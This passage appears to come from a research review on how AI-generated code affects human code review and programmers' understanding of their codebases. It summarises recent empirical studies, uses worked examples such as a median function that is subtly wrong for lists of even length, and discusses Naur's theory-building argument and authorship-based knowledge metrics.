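Human reviewers don't automatically know the reasons that nobody recorded. If the team had documented that credit limits include bills not yet due, an AI reviewer could use that fact as well as a person could. If only one long-serving employee knows it, that employee is valuable, but a newcomer who reads every line may still miss it. Better documentation would therefore weaken part of the case for human review. LaToza raises the possibility that people will instead write less down because they get their answers from AI.

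Many teams will probably compromise. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks for syntax errors and policy breaches before a human reviews the change rigorously. Some practitioners quoted by Agarwal and colleagues would go further and have people review only changes with serious consequences, leaving routine ones to automated checks. The benchmark results support this for simple, self-contained changes. But the invoice change also looks simple, and someone has to know about the credit limits to classify it as risky.

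Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged into public GitHub projects had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. However, in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Whether agent-written or human-written code gets more independent review can depend on whether those cases are counted.

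Moving people to higher-level supervision may also cause problems later. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the more reviewers concentrate on intent and architecture, the more "comprehension debt" a team builds up, meaning its members understand less and less of their own code. This could happen even if the reviewers are careful. A reviewer judging the purpose of the invoice change needs to know that credit limits depend on the total, and people often learn such things while reading code for some other reason. Agarwal and colleagues based this proposal on practitioners' arguments and have not tested it.

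## How AI-written code alters the cues reviewers rely on

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a function that finds the median, the middle value of a list of numbers, and submits the result for review:

```
def median(xs):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    # Sort the values, then take the one in the middle.
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

A reader who works top-down can approve this function in seconds. Its name gives the reader the hypothesis that it computes a median, and the description repeats it. A median function has to sort the values and pick one from the middle, and the last line does both. By Brooks's standard, the reader now fully understands the function.

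Tracing the function with three numbers seems to confirm this, but a fourth number changes the result:

| Step | [10, 20, 30] | [10, 20, 30, 40] |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the list | 3 | 4 |
| Length divided by two, rounded down | 1 | 2 |
| Value at that position, counting from zero | 20 | 30 |
| Correct median | 20 | 25 |

The median of a list with an even number of values is normally the average of the two middle values, but the function returns the larger of the two. It is correct for every list of odd length, so a reader tracing the code will find the fault only if they think to try one of even length.

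Reviewers may learn more from tidiness in a person's code than in a model's. A programmer who writes a careful description may well have thought carefully about the problem, whereas a language model can write a good description of a bad function. Agarwal and colleagues call this quality of generated code "surface plausibility". One practitioner in their sample warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and they propose that reviewers read polished code less closely and so miss more faults. Other practitioners had become suspicious of generated code and read it more slowly. These are opinions, but researchers have since measured parts of the argument.

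### Tidy code and correct code

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, gave five language models 2,735 Python tasks from open-source projects and LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. They used a statistical model to score the readability of the generated solutions and of human-written ones from before 2022. The generated solution scored higher in 57% of comparisons for the open-source tasks and 51% for the puzzles, so the two kinds of code were about equally readable, with a slight advantage for AI.

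Generated solutions that failed their tests did not differ significantly in readability from those that passed. Only about 5% of the puzzle solutions failed, so a small difference would be hard to detect, but the result supports the claim that generated code looks much the same whether or not it works. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research that found more readable code tended to be of higher quality, so tidiness may have been a better clue when people wrote the code, though that research measured quality in other ways.

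The scores came from features such as indentation, line length and the wording of names. They matched human judgements of readability about three-quarters of the time, but no one had to show that they understood the code. Human-written and generated code with similar scores could also have different weaknesses. Two of the researchers examined 1,000 pairs of solutions and found that the less readable human-written code often lacked comments or had an inconsistent style. The less readable generated code was often needlessly complicated, or had comments that only repeated what the code did. For example, the comment in the median function describes the sorting but doesn't explain what happens to a list of even length.

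The number of comments in AI-written code depends on the tool that wrote it. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports a higher proportion of comments in AI-generated files than in human-written ones. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compares five coding agents, finds that the median change from GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor includes comments, while the median change from Codex, Devin or a human programmer has none. A reviewer who treats plentiful comments as a sign of AI authorship will therefore often be wrong.

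### Comments and confidence

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested whether comments help people judge generated code. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Some researchers have suggested that people could check a few assertions about a function's result instead of reading the whole function. For a function that computes the median of a list, a correct assertion might state that the result lies between the smallest and largest values. An assertion that the result must appear in the list sounds just as reasonable but is wrong, because the median of [10, 20, 30, 40] is 25, which is not in the list.

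The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions about short Python functions. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

The gap between the two scores was widest for a function that returns the values two lists share, each listed once. The faulty assertion about it failed only when a shared value occurred more than once in the first list. Of the participants who saw this assertion, 10% rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. As with the median function, the fault appears only in a case the reader has to think of.

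Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. Comments that were true but left out one of the assertion's conditions made people less accurate than exact comments did. These incomplete comments also made people more confident than having no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

Kaufman and Murali then asked ten other programmers to think aloud. When they rejected an assertion, they had usually worked through an input that broke it, but in most of those cases they already suspected a fault. Readers of the median function have little reason to suspect one, so they may never test it with four numbers. In the larger experiment, people who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.

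The experiment included no human-written assertions, so it does not show that generated ones are harder to judge. Some participants may have tended to answer "correct" when unsure, which would raise their score on correct assertions and lower it on incorrect ones. A reviewer with the same tendency would still let faulty changes through.

### Missing reasons

A careful reviewer of the median function might want to ask the author whether 30 was deliberate. It could be, because a shop that wants to show a typical price as an example may prefer one it really charges to the average of two others. A person who wrote the code can often say what they intended, but someone who submitted AI-written code may know only what they asked for. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants rated their understanding of code they had generated slightly lower than that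 of code they had written.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that having to reconstruct the author's reasons slows reviewers down. In their view, reviewers also catch less, because they have no standard to judge the code against, and lose motivation, because they may never find out whether their reconstruction is right. The researchers also cite a study in which agents' descriptions of their changes tended to cover what had changed but not why. In the online discussions analysed in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), reviewers described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

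Some data on review comments fit this account. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were aimed at understanding the change, compared with 17% of their comments on agent-written code. Reviewers of agent-written code were also more likely to suggest an edit without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (33% compared with 12%). They may have asked fewer questions because they expected no useful answer. But they would also ask fewer if the code were clearer, or if they had not read it closely enough to be puzzled.

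Odd code is also harder to interpret when reviewers can't assume that someone wrote it that way for a reason. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking study by Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), a game developer said that if a human had written something strangely complex, there was probably a reason for it, but in an AI-written function the same complexity just looked strange.

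### Reviewing code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues studied how believing that AI wrote a piece of code affects reviewers, independent of the code itself. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. All the code was written by people and came from two popular open-source projects, though the researchers added some faults. In two of the files, highlighted labels attributed certain passages to a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompts that had supposedly produced them. The researchers varied which passages had labels so they could compare how different people read the same lines with and without one.

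Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The largest difference was in a 25-line passage, where the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. They spent about a third longer on a complicated six-line passage, and the label made little difference for the shortest passages. But it did not change how far participants' eyes jumped from one point to the next. The researchers treat short jumps as a sign of thorough reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

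That is a narrow measure of thoroughness, because someone who traces the median function with four numbers might move their eyes much as they would with three. The researchers did not record how many faults people found, so the study cannot show whether the extra time was useful. The label also gave people a prompt to compare with the code, so some of the extra time may have come from this comparison instead of distrust.

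In interviews, 14 of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement, and their eyes moved back and forth as they checked the code against it. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it to learn what the code was for before looking at the code. The other two did both.

Reading the prompt first is efficient, but it can create the same expectations as a function's name. If the prompt for the median function was "write a function that returns the median", a reader who starts there learns nothing new. Comparing the code with the prompt would help more if the prompt specified how to handle an even number of values. A prompt records only what somebody asked for, and the model made the remaining choices. The code may also come from a long conversation instead of a single prompt, so Khojah and colleagues recommend that review tools keep the full history and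 show it on request.

Twenty of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 looked for different faults depending on what they thought AI did badly. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and focused on style and consistency, so they would be the most likely to miss the fault in the median function.

#### Earlier experiments and a larger one

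Researchers had tested similar labels before language models wrote much code. Khojah and colleagues describe a 2020 eye-tracking study by Ian Bertram and co-authors, in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at the tests. In a brain-imaging study by Yu Huang and co-authors, software engineers rejected changes more often when they were labeled as machine-written. The supposed machine had worked alone, with no human responsible for the result. In 2024, Ningzhi Tang and co-authors studied people checking and repairing code from GitHub Copilot. Those who knew where the code came from searched more and switched their gaze more often between code and comments.

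These results suggested a general distrust of machine-written code, but that distrust may be fading. In late 2025, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code (*Where AI Use Is Normalized*, 2026). For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the description said the author had used AI and whether it gave the author a junior or senior title. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. Of these engineers, 98% used AI to write code themselves.

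The researchers did not check how many people noticed the AI label. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the label indicated that the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it did not. So some participants clearly saw the label, but if many missed it, the study would underestimate its effect.

Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from a senior colleague, and the effect was about the same whether or not that colleague had used AI. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students also looked at code differently depending on the author's supposed seniority, though it didn't affect how well they did or whether they accepted the change. A senior title might be some guide to the quality of code that the person wrote, but it is a weaker guide to code they only asked an AI to write,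 unless they also checked it carefully.

### Beginners reading generated code

The reviewers in most of these studies could already program. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 university students who had completed just one programming course. In each of five tasks, students read a problem description and predicted what a correct solution should return for three inputs. They then read generated code for the same problem and predicted what it would return. Half of the functions were wrong, and the researchers told the students that the code might contain faults.

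Students gave all three right answers for the description in 59% of the tasks, but for the code in only 32.5%. Even when they had understood the description, they failed on the code more often than not. They did significantly better when the code was correct. One of the faulty functions worked like this one, which has different names and comments:

```
def backwards_in_order(items):
    # spell every item backwards
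    flipped = [w[::-1] for w in items]
    # put the results in alphabetical order
    flipped.sort()
    # turn every result round once more
    return [w[::-1] for w in flipped]
```

The function should spell each word backwards and sort the results, so "stop" and "tar" should become "pots" and "rat". The last step spells them forwards again, so the function returns "stop" and "tar". Every comment accurately describes the line below it. To find the fault, a student has to compare the whole function with its purpose and notice that the last step undoes the first.

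More than half of the students (18) reported meeting Python features they did not know, such as `[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Thirteen did not know a library function, and seven had trouble with basic ideas, such as a function that calls itself. Fourteen commented on the style, often because the code was more compact than what they had learned to write. Zi and colleagues thought this code was mostly good, concise Python. Code that follows expert conventions can be harder for beginners to read, because an expression that is a beacon for an experienced programmer can be meaningless to them.

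The other main cause was an assumption that the code worked. Of the 32 students, 29 predicted at least once that the code would return their own answer to the problem when it actually returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code was right. Some of the others may have been unable to follow the code and used their own answer as a best guess.

The study had no human-written code for comparison, so these students might have struggled just as much with a colleague's program. The functions came from Code Llama, which is older and much weaker than current models, and those make fewer mistakes on such exercises. But better models would not necessarily write code that is easier for beginners to follow, and if mistakes were rarer, beginners would get less practice finding them.

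### Mistaking ease for understanding

A student who sees `[::-1]` for the first time at least knows that they don't understand it, but readers who find code easy get no such warning. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers used to have a built-in check on their understanding, because they would usually fail to change unfamiliar code if they didn't understand it first. If an AI-generated change has passed its tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it and get no sign that they have misjudged.

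Reviewers of human-written code never had to pass that check either, but the author usually had, so at least one person had probably understood the change. When AI writes the code, possibly nobody has understood the change.

Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis draws on psychology to explain why they may do this badly. One reason is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something like a sewing machine works until someone asks them to explain it. The illusion is stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures, and a reviewer needs to be able to explain why code works. People also take ease as a sign of understanding, so a change that feels simple to read can seem well understood. They also tend to accept an automated system's mistakes and overlook what it has left out, such as a test.

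Spinellis presents no data of his own, and the research he cites was not about code review. But the experiment on assertions supports his main point, since its participants were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. It gives less support to his suggestion that junior programmers are at greater risk, because neither general programming experience nor Python skill predicted who judged the assertions correctly.

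A reviewer can test for the illusion by trying to explain the code without looking at it. For the median function, "it sorts the list and takes the middle value" sounds complete, but it doesn't cover a list of four values, which has no single middle value.

### AI explanations and mental effort

Reviewers can also ask an AI to explain the code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 computer science students six pieces of Java, each about 30 to 70 lines long. The students could ask Google's Gemini about three of them and had to read the other three without it. After each piece, they had a short time to answer four questions about it without AI, though they could still see the code.

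Throughout, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when another task demands more of their attention, so the delay measures mental effort without relying on self-reports. The researchers excluded moments when students typed questions to Gemini, since typing itself would have delayed the response.

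Students responded 11.2% more slowly overall in the tasks with AI. The difference was 12.7% while reading and 6.9% during the questions, when they no longer had access to Gemini. Their scores and their own ratings of effort and difficulty did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it.

The students seem to have worked harder without noticing it or understanding more. But most answered nearly all the questions correctly under both conditions, so the test had little room to show a benefit. AI explanations might still help with code that readers find difficult. The extra effort may have come from using two screens and deciding whether to trust Gemini, which might be easier for students who used such a tool every day.

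Some students read the code first and asked Gemini only to confirm what they thought. Most often, students used Gemini's overview as a guide while reading the code, and checked it more carefully when the code seemed complicated. About a quarter of the students relied largely on the explanation instead of the code. One of them reported missing "a lot of vital information" that reading the code would have provided.

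Students were most willing to accept an explanation unchecked when the code looked simple. The median function also looks simple, and a good explanation of it would mention lists of even length, but a reader who has skipped the code cannot tell whether the explanation left something out.

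## Knowing a codebase by writing, reading or generating it

An experienced programmer who joins the company with the invoice program can read `amount_owed` on the first day, but won't know that the credit limits use this total, or whether someone decided to count bills that aren't due yet. Every newcomer has to learn such things about the codebase, however much they know about programming in general.

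Programmers used to gain much of this knowledge by writing the code. If an agent writes the code, they have to gain that knowledge another way, such as by reading the code, prompting the agent or talking to colleagues.

### Naur's argument

The best-known case for the importance of a program's makers comes from the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that programmers mainly produce knowledge, and that code and documentation are secondary. He calls this knowledge a theory, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Somebody with a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, a programmer with the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond what any document records:

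- Explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the real world, and which parts of the world the program leaves out.
- Explain why each part is the way it is.
- Respond to a request for a change in a way that suits the existing design.

The last of these is central to his argument. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought people recognise such resemblances as they recognise faces or tunes, without being able to state the criteria, so nobody could write down all the resemblances.

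His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A second group wanted to extend the compiler, which another group had written, to handle a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive design documents and access to the original programmers. Even so, several of its main proposals ignored facilities that the documents discussed at length, and would have added patches that spoiled the design. The original programmers saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

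Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs. He thought newcomers could keep it alive only by working closely with people who already have the theory. He considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a theory from documentation alone, and recommended that a new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. By this standard, a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied would never have been alive, because no person ever had its theory.

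A commentary appended to an online copy of Naur's essay gives the main reply. It accepts that documentation cannot convey everything, but argues that it only needs to help the next programmer build an adequate theory. If a team describes its program as an assembly line, for example, newcomers can use what they know about assembly lines to guess where things are. The commentary suggests recording such metaphors, the purpose of each major component and the main interactions between components. Consistent names in the code also help.

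The disagreement is smaller than the word "impossible" suggests, because Naur also writes that a new team could revive a program at great cost, though the team's theory might differ from the original and conflict with the code. His examples show that documents were not enough for certain groups, but they don't prove that documents can never be enough. However, the compiler group overlooked facilities that its documents described in detail, so more documentation might not have helped.

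In the invoice program, a patient reader could discover from the code that credit limits depend on `amount_owed`, but not whether including bills not yet due was a policy or an accident. If nobody recorded the reason, the team can still decide what the rule should be now. The team will then have a workable theory of the program, though not necessarily the one its original programmers had.

### Estimating who knows the code

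A company can't question every programmer about every function, so researchers have tried to estimate people's knowledge from records of their work. Fritz, Ou and Murphy (2009), in *Degree-of-Knowledge*, proposed this formula for one developer's knowledge of one piece of code, such as a function:

```
DOK = α1 × FA + α2 × DL + α3 × AC + β × DOI
```

- FA (first authorship) is 1 if the developer created the code and 0 if somebody else did.
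- DL (deliveries) is the number of later changes the developer has made to it.
- AC (acceptances) is the number of changes other people have made to it. These reduce the score, because they make the developer's knowledge out of date.
- DOI (degree of interest) rises when the developer selects or edits the code in their editor, and falls as they work on other things.

The Greek letters are weights. Fritz and colleagues illustrated how authorship changes over time by giving 1 point for creating a piece of code, 0.5 for each later change and −0.1 for each change by someone else. The table applies these values to three imaginary programmers, with an invented weight of 0.1 for interest. Ana created `amount_owed`, changed it four times and then moved to other work. Ben changed it twice. Carla has never changed it, but she reviewed all six later changes and often opens the function in her editor.

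| Developer | FA | DL | AC | DOI | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 2 − 0.2 + 0 | 2.8 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 + 1 − 0.4 + 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 + 0 − 0.6 + 1 | 0.4 |

Carla has the lowest score, although she may have read the function more recently and more carefully than Ana. Without the interest term, her score would be −0.6, and it would have dropped by 0.1 with each change she reviewed. The interest term counts only what she does in her editor, so reading a diff on a website would not raise her score.

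Fritz and colleagues set the real weights in experiments with nine professional developers. First authorship had the largest effect, but all the other terms improved the estimates too. Interest matters because developers can work closely with a lot of code they have not recently written. At one company, each developer had on average 43 pieces of code with a positive interest score on a given day, but had created or changed only 11 of them in the previous three months.

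Other researchers have used the authorship part of the model to estimate a project's truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would cripple it. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) lists several alternatives, including an even simpler method that assigns all knowledge of a file to the last person who changed it. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) reports a survey of developers on whether the authorship results for their projects were right. Developers of 49 projects, or 84% of those who gave a valid answer, agreed at least partly. Six disagreed because the model kept crediting a file's creator after others had taken over. One developer said that with old enough code, "even the original author will have to approach it with essentially fresh eyes".

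### Forgetting code and learning it through review

In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of forgetting by asking 60 open-source developers how familiar they were with files they had worked on and comparing the answers with their edit histories. Forgetting was an important influence on familiarity. The curve psychologists often use to describe forgetting, which falls steeply at first and then levels off, applied partly to code. Because the developers rated themselves, the results describe how familiar the code felt, not how well they could have explained it.

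Some newer formulas allow for forgetting. For example, the Degree of Expertise model, described in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025), accounts for how recently a developer changed a file, as well as the file's size.

Authorship formulas also leave out what people learn as reviewers. In *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices* (2013), Peter Rigby and Christian Bird used data from companies and open-source projects and found that reviewing increased the number of files a developer knew about by 66% to 150%, depending on the project. But they counted a file as known once someone had reviewed it, so their figures measure how much code reviewers see, not how much they remember or understand.

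*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), by Amiangshu Bosu and co-authors, provides better evidence that this contact is useful. They analysed review comments at Microsoft and found that people who had previously changed or reviewed a file made more useful comments on it than people who were new to it. Reviewing a file may prepare someone to review it again. But teams may also assign reviews to the people who already understand the files best, which would make earlier contact look more useful than it is.

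### When the author on record used AI

If Ana had asked an agent to write `amount_owed` and make her four later changes, and had approved everything without reading it, her score would still be 2.8 because the version history would look the same.

In *The Substrate Collapse*, Wheeler (2026) argues that this problem invalidates every measure of knowledge based on authorship. Such measures were always imperfect, because people forget their code or paste in lines they don't understand. But somebody usually had to write each piece of code, and writing it usually required at least a temporary understanding. The record now looks the same whether the person who merged an agent's code studied it, skimmed it or ignored it, so Wheeler argues that no adjustment, such as giving less credit for very quick approvals, can fix these measures. He predicts, but has not tested, that some teams with reassuring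 truck factors will struggle to fix failures because too few people understand the system.

An entry in the version history can't prove that a particular person understood the code, but that doesn't mean authorship has lost all connection with understanding. People who use AI still have to describe what they want, and they often check and correct the result. The connection would disappear completely only if they learned nothing from doing this.

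Some people who generate code seem to learn little about where things are in it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had built applications with coding agents. The students had read a median of 30% of the generated code, and 61% did not know where each feature was implemented. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked 55 novices how much of their code they considered their own. The average was 44.6% for those who had used ChatGPT and 80.8% for those who had not. People can feel that code is theirs without understanding it, though, and several experiments have tested their understanding directly.

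### Finding faults in written, generated and unseen code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports the most direct comparison. Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, converting a percentage to a grade, and calculating an invoice from customer type and order size. Each participant did one task alone and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. Participants did not know that their understanding would be tested afterwards.

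The programs had to pass the researchers' tests before the researchers planted faults in them, for example by adding one to a number or reversing a condition. They put four faults into each of a participant's two programs and five into a ready-made solution to the remaining task. Participants then searched all three programs for the faults without outside help. The times in the table account for differences in the tasks, their order and the participants' skills.

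| | Wrote it themselves | Used AI chat | Had not seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per fault found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Marked lines that contained no planted fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Share of found faults noticed by remembering the original | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants took about 2.7 times as long to find each fault in unseen code as in code they had written, and 28% longer in AI-assisted code than in their own. All these differences were statistically significant, though the one between self-written and AI-assisted code only narrowly (p = 0.043). Participants therefore understood AI-assisted code less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code they had never seen. This contradicts the strongest version of Wheeler's argument, at least for people who use AI through a chat and have to make the resulting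 code pass tests.

Memory may explain much of the advantage of writing code. Participants found roughly half of all the planted faults in code they had written themselves because they remembered the original, compared with about a quarter in AI-assisted code. They found more faults by other means in the AI-assisted code, possibly because they remembered less of it and had to reason about more.

Remembering the exact wording is less useful in code review, because a diff already marks the lines that have changed. The reviewer has to decide whether the new lines are right, and some of what people learn by writing code could help with that. Five participants said they knew where to look for faults because they had made mistakes while programming. For example, someone who has confused unpaid and overdue invoices may be quick to notice when a colleague does the same.

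AI saved participants about ten minutes per task in this experiment. They needed about 14 and a half minutes with AI and nearly 25 without it, and searching the AI-assisted code for faults took only half a minute longer. But they missed more faults in that code, and in a larger program a missed fault could easily take up more time than AI saved.

In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues also found that participants took longer to find faults if more of their final code came from the AI, or if their prompts repeated more of the words in the task description. Weaker programmers may have relied on the AI more to begin with, which could explain the link.

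Each task involved only one function, and participants looked for faults during the same session, so they had little time to forget. The AI was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its reasoning mode turned off. In preliminary trials it failed the grading task on all ten first attempts, so participants probably had to study and correct its code. A stronger model would give people less reason to do this, and they might learn less. But its code might also match their expectations better, which would make it easier to understand.

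People who wrote the code themselves also spent longer on it than people who used AI, so the results cannot show whether the writing or the extra time mattered more. Nobody in the experiment spent 25 minutes studying a finished program. A reviewer who spent that long reading, running and questioning the code might understand it as well as its author.

### Building a website with an agent

A coding agent leaves a person less to do than a chatbot does, because it edits the files itself. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code and showed them each change for approval. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both assistants used GPT-4.1.

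The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the code that appeared in the questions.

| Question | Agent | Limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
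| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The groups differed most in recognising their own code, where the agent group did little better than guessing. The agent group also did significantly worse on questions about purpose, so the difference was not only in memory for wording. The groups did not differ significantly in predicting the effect of a change, the question closest to a reviewer's work. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question may have been too easy, or that students who use agents still learn how their website behaves.

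Students who scored higher on an initial web programming quiz understood their finished code better, whether they had used the agent or the chatbot. They also built better websites in the chatbot group, but not in the agent group, because almost everyone's website there was good. A teacher or manager could not have told from the agent group's websites alone which students understood their code.

Students in the agent group who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. Both averages were below the chatbot group's. Only seven students approved changes file by file, and they had also done better on the initial quiz, so their way of reviewing may not explain their higher scores.

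All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their website with only the limited chatbot to help them. The two groups did about equally well. The agent group started with better code but understood it less well, and these two effects appear to have cancelled out.

The agent group's game code averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group, so the agent group had more to understand. The difference in comprehension remained after the researchers adjusted for how many requirements each website met, but they did not adjust for program length. Within the agent group, students with shorter programs understood them better. Length could therefore explain part of the difference between the groups.

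### Explaining code that is still in view

Participants in that study didn't have their code in front of them, so they had to rely partly on memory. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues let people look back at their programs, as a reviewer can. Their 69 participants were 14 professional developers, 8 researchers and 47 students. Each did one task with whatever AI tools they liked and another without AI. The tasks included writing a program to manage a gift list and adding features to a Snake game.

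After each task, an AI model generated questions about the participant's own code, and the researchers removed the trivial or unclear ones. Depending on the question, participants had to identify the lines that performed a certain operation, explain the program's logic, or give their reasons for a choice.

The researchers estimated that AI reduced the probability of a correct answer by about six percentage points across the whole experiment. The odds ratio was 0.58, so AI reduced the odds of a correct answer by 42%, which is a much smaller change when expressed as a probability. For example, a 90% chance of answering correctly is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.58 gives about 5.2 to 1, or an 84% chance.

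The experiment does not establish that AI weakens people's grasp of reasons more than their knowledge of where code is located. The effect was statistically significant for questions that required an explanation but not for those about location. However, the estimated odds ratios were 0.45 and 0.61, and their margins of error overlapped widely.

The largest loss was on the task where AI had helped most. Twelve master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch, some with AI and some without. Those with AI completed 90% of the task on average, compared with 46% for the others, but they answered only 55% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 93% for the others. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that having the code available does not fully make up for not having written it, at least within the 20 minutes participants had for the questions.

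### Changing an unfamiliar codebase

The questions in these experiments were mostly about new code, but programmers also have to understand the older code around it, which they may not have written. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two similar features to a sports application of about 3,800 lines, with 30 minutes for each feature. The students added the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, and after each one they answered questions about the existing code.

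The 15 students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores hardly changed, at 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without it (p = 0.59). Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, so practice may have hidden some harm to their understanding. Fatigue, on the other hand, could have lowered their scores with Copilot. An experiment this small could also have missed a moderate difference. Alakmeh and co-authors, as summarised by Oertel and colleagues, also found no major difference in 21 people's comprehension with and without AI.

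These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Balepur and colleagues. Writing a feature by hand teaches a person a lot about that feature, but perhaps not much about the rest of the application. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, students answered only about half the questions correctly even when they had written the new code themselves.

The researchers also compared the eight students who scored highest after using Copilot with the other seven. The high scorers went from writing code back to looking at it about 11 times on average, compared with about twice for the others. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24% for the others. Regularly checking how new lines fit into the existing code may help people understand both. But students who already understood the code better would also have found it easier to check, and the researchers did not assign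 anyone to check it regularly.

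## The case that reading skill comes from writing code

A reviewer reading an unfamiliar program has to rely on general programming knowledge, such as plans, conventions and a sense of where faults tend to be. Today's experienced reviewers built up this knowledge while writing code. Some programmers conclude that newcomers will have to do the same, and that experts who leave the writing to AI will lose this knowledge.

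*If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it* (Ekrem, 2026) makes this case by comparing programming with other crafts. Ekrem imagines the jazz guitarist John Scofield giving up playing and instead telling other musicians how to play, listening until the result is good enough for a record. Ekrem also imagines an author who stops writing and only comments on other people's prose, most of it AI-generated. He expects that author's writing to get steadily worse.

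Ekrem is probably right about the author's writing, but reviewing code is more like judging somebody else's chapter. His comparison doesn't show that the author would get worse at judging chapters, or that the guitarist would stop hearing wrong notes. And if people get better at whatever they practise, reviewers should practise reviewing. Ekrem therefore also has to claim that writing code teaches something that readers of code need and can't easily learn by reading.

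The strongest version of the claim is that nobody can become an expert reviewer without writing a lot of code, and that experts who stop writing code gradually get worse at reviewing it. A weaker version is that an hour of writing code improves reading skill more than an hour of reading it does. In that case, newcomers could make up for writing less by reading more.

### What writing might teach a reader

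Writing code could teach people the programming plans that expert readers recognise. To write a running total, a programmer has to decide where the total starts, what to add on each pass through the loop and when to return the result. Somebody reading the invoice function can skip these decisions because they can recognise the plan from the name `total`. In the recall experiment by McKeithen and colleagues, students who had finished one programming course remembered a loop that beginners did not. But students on these courses usually both read and write programs, so the result can't show which activity taught them the pattern.

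Making mistakes could also teach programmers where faults arise. A programmer who once wrote `low < high` in a binary search, and spent an hour finding out why it missed some values, has good reason to check that condition in a colleague's code. People who read only finished code miss this experience, because the author has usually fixed such mistakes before others see the code.

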